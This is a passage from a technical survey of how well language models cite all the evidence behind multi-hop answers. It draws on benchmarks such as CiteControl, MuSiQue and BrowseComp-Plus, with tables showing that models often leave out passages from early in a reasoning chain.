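- It chose Henry because he was the only candidate, and cited Floris's passage because the question mentions him.
- It read that Floris's mother was Matilda, remembered who her father was, and cited her passage because it contained Henry's name.
- It remembered the whole chain and cited the two passages that matched it.

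Answer F1, citation F1 and both kinds of joint F1 are 1 in all four cases. A perfect entailment judge would also accept all four, because the cited passages prove the answer. But the model used both passages as evidence only in the first case. The scores correctly measure the support that the reader receives, but not how the model found the answer.

Rerunning the model with one passage removed at a time can help show which passages an answer depends on. *ProvenAI* does this for a HotpotQA question about whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Its influence score gives 80% of the weight to changes in the answer's wording and 20% to changes in the citations. The model's citations matched the gold list. However, removing one of the cited passages had little effect, while removing any one of seven uncited passages changed the output noticeably.

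This is a single example, and the method sets its threshold to label about half of the passages as influential, so at least a few uncited passages would have received that label anyway. Removing passages one at a time can also miss passages the model used. If the model also learned in training that Matilda's father was Henry, removing the passage about her won't change the answer, even if the model relied on that passage the first time.

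Automatic judges don't solve the problem. Abbas and colleagues used an entailment model to compare each claim with its cited passage, and it was hardly better than chance at separating remembered answers from those based on the passages, with an AUROC of 0.53 for Qwen2.5-7B. They argue that any check of support must fail because a model answering from memory chooses a passage that agrees with its answer. That argument is good when the passages are unaltered. In their experiment, however, the passages cited for remembered answers no longer contained the claimed value, so an accurate judge should have rejected them. This result is therefore better evidence that the judge was weak than that every check of support must fail.

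For a reader who only wants to check that Henry was Floris's grandfather, a citation the model didn't use may be as good as one it did, since the two passages prove it either way. Whether the model used the passages matters when engineers update the documents, because the update works only if the answer follows the new text. When Abbas and colleagues changed dates by two to five years, Qwen2.5-14B still gave the old date in 8.5% of cases. A reader who opened the source cited for such an answer would find a different date.

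## Why models leave out passages from early in the chain

A model can be given every gold passage and answer correctly but cite only some of the passages. For the question about Floris de Voogd, it is more likely to leave out the passage about Floris than the one about Matilda, which contains the answer. The main evidence comes from CiteControl, a benchmark that Buchmann and Gurevych first released in October 2025 and have since revised. It measures how much of the evidence is missing from the citations when the answer is right.

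### Citing one passage and citing several

CiteControl supplies about 20 documents with each question, always including the gold ones. Its four datasets differ in how many documents the answer depends on and whether the answer's words appear in them:

| Questions | Gold documents | Where the answer's words appear |
|---|---|---|
| RepliQA: factual questions | 1 | In the gold document |
| BoolQ-M: yes/no questions about invented names | 1 | Nowhere |
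| MuSiQue: chains of two to four facts | 2 to 4 | In the last document of the chain |
| NeoQA, two-hop: chains across invented news stories | 2 | Mainly in one of the two |
| NeoQA, time-span: the time between two events | 2 | Nowhere |

Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models, and nearly all of them cited the relevant document when one was enough. Every model with more than three billion parameters had a filtered recall above 95% on both single-document datasets, and GPT-5.2 scored 100%. Only very small models did poorly, such as Llama-3.2-1B, which scored 41.4% on RepliQA. Most models can therefore follow the citation format and find a relevant document among 20.

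Every model did worse on MuSiQue. In the table below, the figures for wrong answers and for incomplete citations are derived from the paper's other numbers.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Gold passages cited, all questions | Gold passages cited, wrong answers | Gold passages cited, right answers (filtered recall) | Right answers missing a gold passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 68.6% | 80.2% | 65% | 87.0% | 30% |
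| GPT-5-Mini | 64.5% | 73.2% | 60% | 80.5% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.4% | 62.5% | 46% | 76.1% | 52% |
| Phi-4 | 36.3% | 64.7% | 59% | 75.4% | 55% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.6% | 41.1% | 38% | 49.1% | 88% |

Recall is lower across all questions than across those answered correctly because a model that misses a passage tends to get the answer wrong. If it misses Matilda's passage, it can't cite the passage or use it to identify her father. Counting only right answers removes most of these cases. In the remaining failures, which are more puzzling, the model names the right person but leaves out part of the proof.

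Llama-3.3-70B cited about half of the gold passages for its right answers, but only about one right answer in eight cited all of them. Its recall of 49.1% is not much better than the 41% a model would get by citing exactly one gold passage for every MuSiQue question. Model size doesn't explain the low recall, since the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.3%.

### Which passages go missing

Buchmann and Gurevych found that recall on MuSiQue was highest for the last passage in the chain, which contains the answer, and dropped sharply for earlier ones.

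They also found that, on average, the last passage contains 97% of the words in the reference answer, the passage before it contains 12%, and earlier ones contain 7% or 8%. Distractors contain 10%, so searching only for the answer's words would not distinguish an early gold passage from a distractor. The question's words are little help either, since 36% to 46% of them appear in a gold passage, depending on its position, and 43% appear in a distractor.

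The drop may partly reflect chain length. Only three-hop and four-hop questions have a passage two or more steps before the last, and those questions are harder anyway. NeoQA's two-hop questions avoid this problem because each has one earlier and one later article, and most models still cited the later one more often. But Buchmann and Gurevych identified the later article as whichever shared more words with the answer, so the NeoQA result is direct evidence that most models favor the article with more of the answer's wording, and only indirect evidence that they favor the later one.

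Two search programs, BM25 and Dragon, showed a different pattern when Buchmann and Gurevych gave them each question with its correct answer and had them rank the passages. Both found the first passage of a four-hop chain more often than the second, probably because the question names someone or something in the first. Dragon found 70.4% of MuSiQue's gold passages, a higher share than 13 of the 18 language models cited. The comparison favors Dragon, which had the correct answer to every question and always returned a full list, whereas a language model can stop after one citation. Still, Dragon is a small program that doesn't reason, so many of the passages that language models leave out can't be very hard to find.

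### Whether the answer's wording attracts the citation

Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that when a passage contains the answer word for word, models cite it and neglect the passages that led to it.

On yes/no questions, the word "yes" doesn't identify the passage that supports it. BM25, which matches words, found the right passage only 68.3% of the time, but most language models cited it almost every time. These models can cite a passage that doesn't contain their answer, so the answer's absence from a passage doesn't cause omissions on its own.

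However, the yes/no questions were also easy because their distractors were random paragraphs from unrelated questions. On average, the gold passage contained 72% of the question's words and the distractors contained 27%, so usually only one passage was on the right topic. MuSiQue's distractors can't be ruled out by topic in this way. The absence of the answer's words might matter much more when 18 other passages look equally relevant.

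The time-span questions are a better comparison because they need two articles, as NeoQA's two-hop questions do. For one question, the model has to use a date from each article to work out how long passed between a property company sharing a review's findings and a technical firm discovering a fault in surveillance cameras. The answer is 28 days. Most models cited a larger share of the evidence for time-span questions than for two-hop questions, although neither article for a time-span question states the answer. This result is expected if an article with a matching phrase draws citations away from the other.

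A model may also leave out the early article because it didn't need it. Answering a time-span question requires both dates, so a model that answers correctly almost certainly used both articles. A two-hop question with six answer options is easier to get right from one article, through disconnected reasoning, and a model that did this and cited only that article would have cited everything it used. The comparison can't distinguish such a model from one that used the early article and didn't cite it.

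Word overlap with the question doesn't seem to explain why most models cited the early article in a two-hop question less often than a time-span article. The early article contains 71% of the question's words, slightly more than the 67% for a time-span article.

### Other models and longer texts

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested whether models cite both halves of a two-step inference. They hid two sentences in texts of 10,000 to a million characters. One sentence mentions that a character, such as Stuart, has been vegan for years. The other explains that brandade is made with salted cod. The model had to name the character who can't eat brandade and give the numbers of all the lines it used to reach the answer.

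| Model | Cited the line about the character | Cited the line about the food |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| o3-mini | 54.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |

GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 followed the pattern in CiteControl and usually omitted the linking fact. o3-mini did the reverse, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash cited both lines nearly every time on this task. The pattern evidently depends on the model.

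The test is only roughly comparable to CiteControl. Its rates seem to cover every trial, not only those with right answers, so some omissions may come from failing to find a line in a very long text. The linking sentences can also name a character ("Then Stuart mentioned that brandade is..."), which weakens the contrast in wording, and most models already know what brandade is.

To deal with that last problem, Banerjee and colleagues ran a version in which the linking fact was false, such as a claim that falafel contains minced lamb, so that models had to rely on the text. If models omitted the linking line only because they already knew the fact, they should have cited it more reliably here. For GLM-5.2, the gap between the share of answers that were right and the share that were both right and correctly cited shrank from 6 points to 2. But for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the Sonnet models, the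 share that were both right and correctly cited fell sharply, and by more than the share that were right, so prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation for those models.

Models that cited both hidden sentences did much worse on real news. Banerjee and colleagues gave three models 50 questions from MultiHop-RAG, with all the gold articles and 20 others. GPT-5 answered 86% of the questions correctly, but it both answered correctly and cited every gold line for only 28%, so about a third of its correct answers had complete citations. Sonnet 4.5 answered 82% correctly and did both for 8%, or about a tenth of its correct answers. On a larger sample of 200 questions, about a third of GLM-5.2's correct answers had complete citations.

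The paper attributes much of this gap to models that cite only one of two required facts. But its scoring required models to cite the exact sentences in the annotation, two to four for each question, even though news articles often state the same fact more than once. Liu and colleagues also found that models could answer many MultiHop-RAG questions without linking the facts, so some of the uncited articles may not have contributed to the answer.

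The pattern also appears in *CiteVQA* (2026), a test of citation in visual documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro's evidence recall fell from 68.9% with a single document to 55.3% when the evidence was spread over several, while answer accuracy stayed fairly steady.

### Too few citations or the wrong ones

A list of citations can be incomplete because it is too short or because it has a distractor in place of a gold passage. On MuSiQue, short lists were the more common problem for most models. When GPT-5.2's citations were incomplete, it cited an average of one passage fewer than the question required, and 89% of the passages it cited were correct. Qwen3-32B cited 1.2 too few on average, also with 89% correct. Even when their citations were incomplete, all models except the smallest Llama almost always cited at least one passage.

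Phi-4 was an exception. It fell short by only half a passage, but just 73% of its citations were correct. Llama-3.2-1B fell furthest short and was also the least precise, but among the other 17 models, those that came closer to the required number of citations tended to be less precise. A prompt that only asked for more citations might therefore add distractors as well as evidence.

The cleanest sign of under-citation comes from an experiment with no distractors. Huang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, before any training of their own, only the gold passages for each question. A model that listed every title it received would have had a citation F1 of 100. The results were far lower:

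| Dataset | Citation F1, gold passages only | Citation F1, with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.3 | 36.5 |
| MuSiQue | 58.2 | 25.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 54.5 | 40.2 |

These averages include wrong answers, so they don't measure citation failure in the strict sense. But in the gold-only condition the model could lose points only by leaving passages out or getting their titles wrong. Citing one passage per question, with its title copied correctly, would have scored 66.7 on HotpotQA, more than the model achieved, and 57.0 on MuSiQue, about the same as the model.

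Faulty formatting could also lower scores, because the model had to put its answer and the titles in a fixed template. Huang and colleagues also trained versions of the model with rewards for formatting alone. On MuSiQue with only gold passages, this raised answer F1 from 41.2 to between 50.6 and 58.0, depending on the training questions, so bad formatting had probably been lowering the answer score. Citation F1 stayed between 55.6 and 57.2. So formatting is unlikely to be the main reason citations were missing in this condition, unless the training fixed the template but also shortened the lists. With distractors, however, formatting training raised citation F1 from 25.4 to as much as 42.2.

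### Facts the model already knows

Buchmann and Gurevych illustrate citation failure with a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another dates a coup there to 28 March 2004. A model that can name the capital without the first document may not cite it. Their scoring still requires that citation, because citations are for the reader, who may not know the capital.

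To test whether memory causes such omissions, Buchmann and Gurevych asked each model the MuSiQue questions without passages. They classed a question as known if the model's answer F1 was above 0.7 or unknown if it was below 0.3, and excluded the rest. They compared filtered recall on the two groups and found that models cite MuSiQue's evidence better when they already know the answer. On the two single-document datasets, knowing the answer helped some models and hurt others.

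A model that has memorised the whole chain may recognise its passages more easily. But the known questions were probably also easier. Detkov and colleagues found that models recall short chains far better than long ones, and a two-hop question has fewer passages to leave out. Comparing known and unknown questions with the same number of hops would help separate the two explanations. The test also checks only whether the model can give the final answer unaided, so it doesn't cover the Kinshasa case, in which the model has memorised one early fact and has to get the rest from the passages.

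### What the prompt asks for

CiteControl's prompt may encourage models to leave out early passages. It requires a single phrase with no explanation, and MuSiQue's answers average 2.3 words. In one of the prompt's examples, the question is when the institute that owned the newspaper *The Collegian* was founded. The answer is "1960", followed by the numbers of two passages. The first passage supplies the institute's name, but the name never appears in the response. Both citations have to follow "1960", although only one of the passages links that year to a founding.

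The prompt clearly instructs models to cite "all paragraphs that are needed to verify the answer" and includes three worked examples that show the format. Models still left passages out, so misinterpreting the instructions can't be the whole reason.

The prompt that Huang and colleagues used is more ambiguous. It limits citations to the passages "you used in your final answer", which a model could interpret as excluding Floris's passage, since it used that passage to find Matilda but not to name Henry. But the prompt also includes a section for reasoning before the answer, and the untrained model's responses to MuSiQue questions with distractors averaged 168 tokens, which left room to write out the chain. When given only gold passages, the model still left out much of the evidence, so being able to reason first doesn't seem to be enough to make it cite the whole chain.

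CiteControl's results are consistent with this. Of the models it tested, only the Qwen3 and GPT models reason before they answer. Phi-4, which does not, had a filtered recall of 75.4%, compared with 69.7% for Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model of about the same size. The comparison is loose because each model's score covers only the questions it answered correctly, and Phi-4 answered fewer correctly. Still, it doesn't suggest that reasoning alone leads to complete citations.

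A stricter citation format doesn't solve the problem either. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* required a citation and a supporting quotation after every claim, but most responses still cited only a few of the gold documents. On the biomedical questions, Qwen3-8B's document-level citation F1 fell from 58.1 when only the prompt set the format to 43.4 when software enforced it, perhaps partly because the software discarded responses that failed.

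Models in that study were especially prone to omitting citations on yes/no questions, whereas in CiteControl they cited the right passage for nearly all such questions. CiteControl's yes/no prompt asks for one passage and gives examples, which makes the expected number of citations clear. The contrast suggests that whether models include citations depends at least as much on how the prompt requests them as on the form of the answer.

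Asking for citations can also make answers less accurate. When Banerjee and colleagues required citations for their news questions, GPT-OSS-120B's answer accuracy fell from 75% to 54%, although Sonnet 4.5's rose from 68% to 82% on the smaller set.

### Citing each step

A rule that every claim needs a citation doesn't help much if the whole response is one claim, such as "Floris's maternal grandfather was Henry I". Suppose the model instead has to write two statements and cite a source for each:

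1. Floris de Voogd's mother was Matilda of Brabant.
2. Matilda's father was Henry I, Duke of Brabant.

Floris's passage contains the name "Matilda of Brabant", so it now has the same advantage for the first statement as Matilda's passage has for the second. If models tend to cite passages that contain the words they have just written, citing by step should recover many of the missing passages. It would help less if the model had guessed the answer or recalled a fact from memory, unless the format required it to go back and find a source.

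*SupportChain* (2026), a method for small models, uses this kind of format. The model first splits the question into single-hop questions. For each one, a search program retrieves eight passages, and the model has to name the passage it used, copy one sentence from it and give a short answer. The copied sentence appeared in the cited passage in 95% to 99% of hops, so small models can evidently keep to the format. But the figure doesn't measure whether the sentence supports the step, and if the model leaves a hop out of its plan, it won't cite anything for that hop.

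Diehl and Lim (2026), in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, report better citations from a related method. Their agent sees only the titles of the supplied passages and chooses which to read. As it reads, it keeps a list of what it still needs to find out and a list of conclusions, each with the sentences that support it. The same model then receives the question and everything the agent read, but not the conclusions, and writes the answer and its citations.

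On 1,000 MuSiQue questions, this agent's answer F1 was 52.0 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 57.5 with GPT-4.1 Mini, compared with 40.8 and 34.4 for an agent that read and answered without the lists. Its citation F1 was also higher with both models. The citation scores include wrong answers, and the simpler agent more often produced output that the scoring program couldn't read. The two agents also read different passages, so the improvement may come from finding more evidence rather than citing it more fully.

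The model writes all the scored citations at the end, as in CiteControl, after the method has discarded the conclusions from the individual steps. To isolate the effect of citing by step, a researcher would have to give one model the same passages under two prompts, with citations required after each step in one and only after the answer in the other, and compare filtered recall at each position in the chain.

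## What happens as the number of hops grows

A model that cites only the passage containing the answer gives the reader half of the evidence for a two-hop question, but only a quarter for a four-hop question. If models keep citing this way on longer chains, the quality of their citations should fall more than the accuracy of their answers, which is what Huang and colleagues found.

A "widening gap" between answers and citations can mean at least three things: the difference between average answer F1 and average citation F1 grows, one score falls further than the other from its two-hop level, or a larger share of right answers have incomplete citations. For Huang and colleagues' trained models, the difference between the averages shrank, while citation F1 fell further than answer F1. Their scores don't show how the share of right answers with incomplete citations changed.

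### Scores at two, three and four hops

Huang and colleagues tested four versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 MuSiQue questions. One version had no extra training. The other three had trained on about 20,000 MuSiQue questions and differed in how many distractors came with the training questions. For each test question, the researchers supplied every gold passage and up to 18 distractors. Each version answered every question three times, and the researchers averaged answer F1 and passage-level citation F1 separately.

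| Distractors in training | Score | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | Change, two to four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Answer F1 | 28.94 | 23.09 | 21.65 | −7.29 |
| | Citation F1 | 29.46 | 22.62 | 17.80 | −11.66 |
| | Harmonic joint score | 29.19 | 22.85 | 19.53 | −9.66 |
| All, throughout | Answer F1 | 48.95 | 44.94 | 39.22 | −9.73 |
| | Citation F1 | 70.47 | 63.84 | 48.23 | −22.24 |
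| | Harmonic joint score | 57.77 | 52.75 | 43.26 | −14.51 |
| Gradually more | Answer F1 | 52.04 | 45.53 | 39.74 | −12.30 |
| | Citation F1 | 74.38 | 67.08 | 52.74 | −21.64 |
| | Harmonic joint score | 61.23 | 54.24 | 45.33 | −15.90 |
| Almost none, then all | Answer F1 | 57.03 | 54.11 | 51.16 | −5.87 |
| | Citation F1 | 76.27 | 67.51 | 50.94 | −25.33 |
| | Harmonic joint score | 65.26 | 60.08 | 51.05 | −14.21 |

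Citation F1 fell further than answer F1 in all four versions. The gap was widest for the best version (the last three rows), which lost 33% of its two-hop citation F1 but only 10% of its two-hop answer F1. The untrained version lost 40% of its citation F1 and 25% of its answer F1.

In the trained versions, the difference between the citation and answer scores shrank as the number of hops grew. Citation scores started 19 to 22 points above answer scores but fell more. For the best version, the difference was 19.2 points at two hops, 13.4 at three and almost zero at four. A plot of only that difference would show the gap closing, but not that the citations got much worse. The scores moved apart only in the untrained version, from nearly equal at two hops to 3.9 points apart at four.

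The same score can reflect different quality on answer F1 and citation F1. An answer F1 of 51 usually means that about half of the answers are right, but a model can reach a citation F1 of 51 without giving a complete list of citations for any answer.

The four-hop scores come from a small sample, probably about 168 of the 1,000 questions, since the overall averages fit the mix of hop counts in MuSiQue's full validation set. An average answer F1 near 50 on so few questions has a margin of error of roughly seven points, so chance alone could explain the best version's 5.9-point fall in answer F1, but not a 25-point fall in citations.

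### How far a fixed number of citations explains the fall

If a model always cites the same number of correct passages, its citation F1 falls on longer chains because the gold list grows. The formulas for under-citation predict how fast. The table gives each citation score as a percentage of the corresponding two-hop score:

| | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|
| Formula: always one correct passage | 75% | 60% |
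| Untrained version | 77% | 60% |
| Formula: always two correct passages | 80% | 67% |
| Three trained versions | 89% to 91% | 67% to 71% |

As the number of hops grew, the untrained version's scores fell by almost exactly the same percentages as they would for a model that always cites one correct passage. It can't have cited one correct passage on every question, because its two-hop score would then have been 67, not 29. But if it failed to produce usable citations on the same share of questions at every number of hops, all its scores would shrink by the same factor and the percentage declines would stay the same.

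The trained versions held up better than either formula at three hops, then fell to about the level of the two-passage formula at four. Reversing the formula gives a rough idea of how many passages they cited. If a model cites only gold passages and does equally well on every question, then:

correct passages cited = number of hops × citation F1 ÷ (2 − citation F1)

For the best version, this estimate gives 1.2 correctly cited passages at two hops, 1.5 at three and 1.4 at four. The real numbers were probably higher, since the model would have cited some distractors and done better on some questions than on others. Even so, the number of correct citations probably grew much more slowly than the number needed.

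The best version's citation F1 fell from 0.76 on two-hop questions to 0.51 on four-hop questions, so on the longer chains it must have cited a smaller share of the gold passages, more distractors, or both. Overlooking each gold passage with the same probability wouldn't explain the drop. If a model cited each gold passage with a probability of 0.7 and cited nothing else, its average F1 would be 0.77 on two-hop questions and would rise slightly to 0.80 on four-hop questions, because one omission matters less on a longer list. Buchmann and Gurevych's finding that models cite passages from early in the chain less often would help to explain a smaller share.

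The way the model was trained may have held down its four-hop scores. Huang and colleagues note that the vast majority of questions in their datasets have two hops, so the model had little training in citing four passages. Their reward may also have discouraged it from doing so. A full set of correct citations earned 5 points and each wrong citation subtracted 2, so one correct citation was worth 2.5 points on a two-hop question but only 1.25 on a four-hop question. Citing an uncertain passage therefore raised the expected reward only if the passage had more than a 44% chance of being gold on a two-hop question, or 62% on a four-hop question. The reward can't be the main cause of the drop, though, because the untrained version never received it and lost an even larger proportion of its citation score.

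### Whether right answers lose their citations

These averages include wrong answers, which tend to have worse citations, so citation F1 falls partly because wrong answers become more common. For the best version, this effect is small. If its answer F1 is close to its share of right answers, wrong answers became about 6 percentage points more common between two and four hops. Even if every right answer had perfect citations and every wrong one had none, that increase would lower average citation F1 by only 6 points. The other 19 points must come from worse citations for right answers, wrong answers or both.

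The averages don't show whether citations got worse for right answers or only for wrong ones. If every right answer had perfect citations at every hop count, the citation F1 of the wrong answers would have to fall from 45 at two hops to 29 at three and 0 at four to produce the best version's scores. That is possible but hard to believe, since even GPT-5.2 left out a gold passage on about 30% of its right answers to MuSiQue questions. If right and wrong answers instead had equally good citations, the right answers' citation F1 would have fallen from 76 to 51.

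The share of right answers with incomplete evidence could therefore have stayed at zero or risen steeply. To find out which, a researcher would have to check how many of the right answers at each hop count cite every gold passage.

### Answer scores on longer chains

The best version's answers were nearly as good at four hops as at two, but that result doesn't carry over to harder tests. Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, rewrote MuSiQue's chains with invented facts, so that models couldn't answer from memory. They also added false chains, which branch off from the true one at different hops and lead to a wrong answer of the right type. All ten models they tested had their lowest answer F1 on four-hop questions. These are six of them:

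| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.56 | 55.03 | 46.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.82 | 49.47 | 36.07 |
| GPT-4o | 52.78 | 47.87 | 36.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.63 | 46.54 | 35.22 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 28.91 | 21.05 | 10.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.69 | 22.49 | 16.44 |

The columns differ in the number of false paragraphs as well as in chain length. Yun and colleagues gave each question as many false chains as it has hops. A chain that branches off at the first of four hops needs four false paragraphs, and one that branches off at the last needs one, so a four-hop question can come with ten false paragraphs, compared with three for a two-hop question. Across all hop counts, adding these paragraphs lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's exact match by 3.1 points, while replacing real facts with invented ones lowered it by 8.2. Without the same comparison at each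 hop count, it is unclear how much of the fall comes from chain length itself.

Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, gave five small open models only the gold passages for MuSiQue questions, with no distractors. Exact match fell from two hops to three for all five models, then rose at four hops for four of them. Qwen2.5-14B scored 41.6% at two hops, 37.7% at three and 48.2% at four. Only Llama-3.1-8B fell at each step, from 40.5% to 35.5% to 32.8%.

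The questions differ at each hop count, so the four-hop ones may have easier answers. Still, if combining four facts were the main difficulty, these models should have struggled even without distractors. It seems more likely that longer chains are harder mainly because the model has to find more passages among the distractors.

In *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection*, answer F1 scores rise with chain length, which appears to contradict the evidence above. Chen and colleagues' model trained on legal contracts scored 37.32% for chains of up to three hops, 38.13% for four or five, and 39.35% for six or more. However, the model received no passages in this test, so the scores measure what it wrote from memory and in the style it had learned. Chain length was the number of linked legal concepts from which another language model had composed the question, and Chen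 and colleagues leave it to future work to check whether answering requires every link.

The same model named only 2.3% of the gold evidence, but that figure combines all chain lengths. The rising scores therefore don't show whether the model still cites the right evidence on longer chains. Chen and colleagues warn that longer chains may also differ in answer length and word overlap, which could raise F1 without any better reasoning.

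### Passages the model overlooks

Zhang and colleagues also examined how overlooking a single passage can make an answer wrong. They gave the models 18 passages, two of them gold, in three blocks of six, and varied the positions of the gold passages. On MuSiQue, changing the distance between the two within a block changed accuracy by only about 1.9 points on average. Moving both to another block changed it by 8.3 points on average, and by 14.8 points for Ministral-8B, a small model from Mistral.

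When the two gold passages were in different blocks, accuracy was close to what it was with both in the worse block. Ministral-8B answered 29.7% of questions correctly with both passages in the first block and 18.7% with both in the middle. With one in each, it answered 21.5% correctly, less than the 24.2% average of those two figures. Zhang and colleagues call this the weakest link effect.

The name slightly overstates the result. If a model had to detect both passages and detected each one independently, the expected score for the split would be the square root of 29.7 × 18.7, or 23.6%. The observed score is only two points lower. But even independent detection makes longer chains more likely to fail, because missing one passage breaks the chain.

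A longer chain also has more passages that can fall where a model reads poorly. If the model reads one of the three blocks poorly and the gold passages are placed at random among the 18, the chance that at least one falls in that block is 57% for two gold passages, 73% for three and 84% for four. Zhang and colleagues report that the effect also appears on three-hop and four-hop questions.

To test whether the models had overlooked the passages or failed to connect them, the researchers added an instruction naming the two documents that contained the answer. With both gold passages in the last block, this raised accuracy on MuSiQue by 4.8 to 11.5 points across models. The models could therefore connect many of the facts once told which documents to use. The instruction also cut the search from 18 passages to two, making the task easier, so the gain is an upper limit on the accuracy lost to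 overlooking alone.

Reasoning before answering reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The instruction raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 3.0 to 8.6 points, depending on the block, when the model answered directly, and by 2.6 to 5.3 points when it reasoned first. The experiment did not score citations, but a model that overlooks a passage is unlikely to cite it.

### Passages the search never finds

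All of these experiments supplied the gold passages. An agent that has to search for them can also fail to find one, and the risk grows with each hop. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, ran a search agent called A-RAG, based on GPT-4o-mini, on 1,000 MuSiQue questions and looked for the cause of each wrong answer. The counts below follow from the percentages and totals they report:

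| | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 518 | 316 | 166 |
| Wrong answers | 267 | 165 | 119 |
| Wrong answers due to missing evidence | 165 | 121 | 96 |
| As a share of wrong answers | 62% | 73% | 81% |
| As a share of all questions | 32% | 38% | 58% |

"Missing evidence" means that the agent failed to retrieve at least one required passage. With a different retriever, the share of wrong answers rose from 58% at two hops to 74% at three and 75% at four. The number of wrong answers despite a full set of evidence fell from 40 at two hops to 2 at four, presumably because the agent seldom had all four passages.

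The labelling may make these shares too low or too high. Each wrong answer received only one label, and missing evidence came last in the order, so if the agent gave up because it couldn't find a passage, the answer counted as giving up. This makes the shares too low. Wei and colleagues could also match only 87.9% of the required paragraphs to text in the search collection, which could make the shares too high. If they counted the rest as missing, about 23% of two-hop questions and 40% of four-hop questions would appear to lack a passage no matter what the agent found.

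A passage is sometimes missing because the agent searched for the wrong thing, not because the retriever failed. One question was who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper *The North Star*. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, but the agent settled on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, and used its remaining searches to look for Nell's marriage. The collection contained the passages about Douglass. Wei and colleagues call this search drift, and it becomes more likely when the agent has more intermediate answers to track.

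One experiment tested how much of the missing evidence the agent could have found. The agent received a running list of its unanswered sub-questions, and the retriever stayed the same, so any newly found passage must have been retrievable before. Wrong answers due to missing evidence fell from 382 to 234 overall. They fell by about half on two-hop questions, from 165 to 84, but only by about a quarter on four-hop questions, from 96 to 73.

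Finding more evidence didn't improve the four-hop answers much. The agent answered about 29% of those questions correctly with the list and 28% without it. Across all questions, it more often marked a sub-question as answered too early, drew the wrong conclusion or gave up. These results cover only response failures, not how often the agent answered correctly without finding all the evidence, which would also leave its citations incomplete.

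### Retrieving evidence and then citing it

A search agent can lose evidence twice, first by not retrieving a document and then by not citing one it has retrieved. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, measured both on 830 difficult research questions, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents each. The agents searched a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, and human annotators had checked the evidence. These are some of the results with the stronger of two retrievers:

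| Model | Accuracy | Evidence retrieved | Evidence cited | Citations that were evidence | Responses with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.1% | 79.0% | 62.3% | 83.4% | 98.0% |
| o3 | 63.5% | 73.2% | 56.2% | 91.8% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36.1% | 50.8% | 42.6% | 58.9% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.4% | 36.9% | 28.2% | 58.5% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.7% | 35.3% | 41.5% | 64.9% | 59.4% |

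GPT-5 cited roughly four-fifths of the evidence it retrieved, so it left out about as much evidence by not citing it as by not finding it. With BM25, the weaker retriever, it retrieved 61.7% of the evidence and cited 51.3%. With the stronger retriever, GPT-5 cited more of the evidence but also left more retrieved evidence uncited.

Gemini 2.5 Pro appears to have cited more evidence than it retrieved, probably because the citation columns cover only responses that contain citations, and it gave citations for only 59% of questions. If responses without citations counted as zero, its share of evidence cited would be about 25%. o3's share would fall from 56% to 44%, while GPT-5's would hardly change, at 61%.

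Some of the uncited evidence may not have been an omission. The agents saw only the first 512 tokens of each document, so the supporting text may have been further down. Some documents may also duplicate others. GPT-5's 62.3% is an average that includes wrong answers, so it isn't filtered recall, and we can't tell from it how many of GPT-5's correct answers had incomplete evidence.

The results also don't show a trend with hop count, because the benchmark doesn't sort its questions by number of hops. An average of 6.1 documents doesn't mean six hops, since a question can need many documents without needing a long chain. For example, it might describe a person by five characteristics, each with its own document, and an agent could check those in any order.

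These models all date from 2025, and search has improved greatly since then. In tests by Vuong and colleagues, GPT-5.4 retrieved about 94% of the evidence on the same benchmark. At that rate, the search misses much less evidence, but retrieval scores don't measure how much of the retrieved evidence a model cites.

### Longer searches

More searching gives an agent a better chance of finding every link, but it also leaves the agent with more sources to keep straight. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as web searches, that two models could make while writing a cited report. They then measured how often each cited page supported the specific claim:

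| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper summarises this as an average drop of about 42%. This figure is in percentage points, and it describes neither model well because it averages a 62-point fall for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point fall for Opus 4.6. More than half of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and 10 calls. Its score changed little from 50 to 100 calls, then dropped another 20 points at 150, which may partly be chance.

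At every limit, at least 92% of the links worked and at least 92% of the cited pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models still chose suitable sources but, because of information overload, attributed facts to the wrong ones.

An agent may make 150 tool calls to answer a broad question with no chain in it, so the number of calls doesn't measure hops. The scoring method may also have contributed to the fall. The scoring program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If longer searches led to longer passages between citations, more sentences would fail when checked against a source the model had cited only for the last one.

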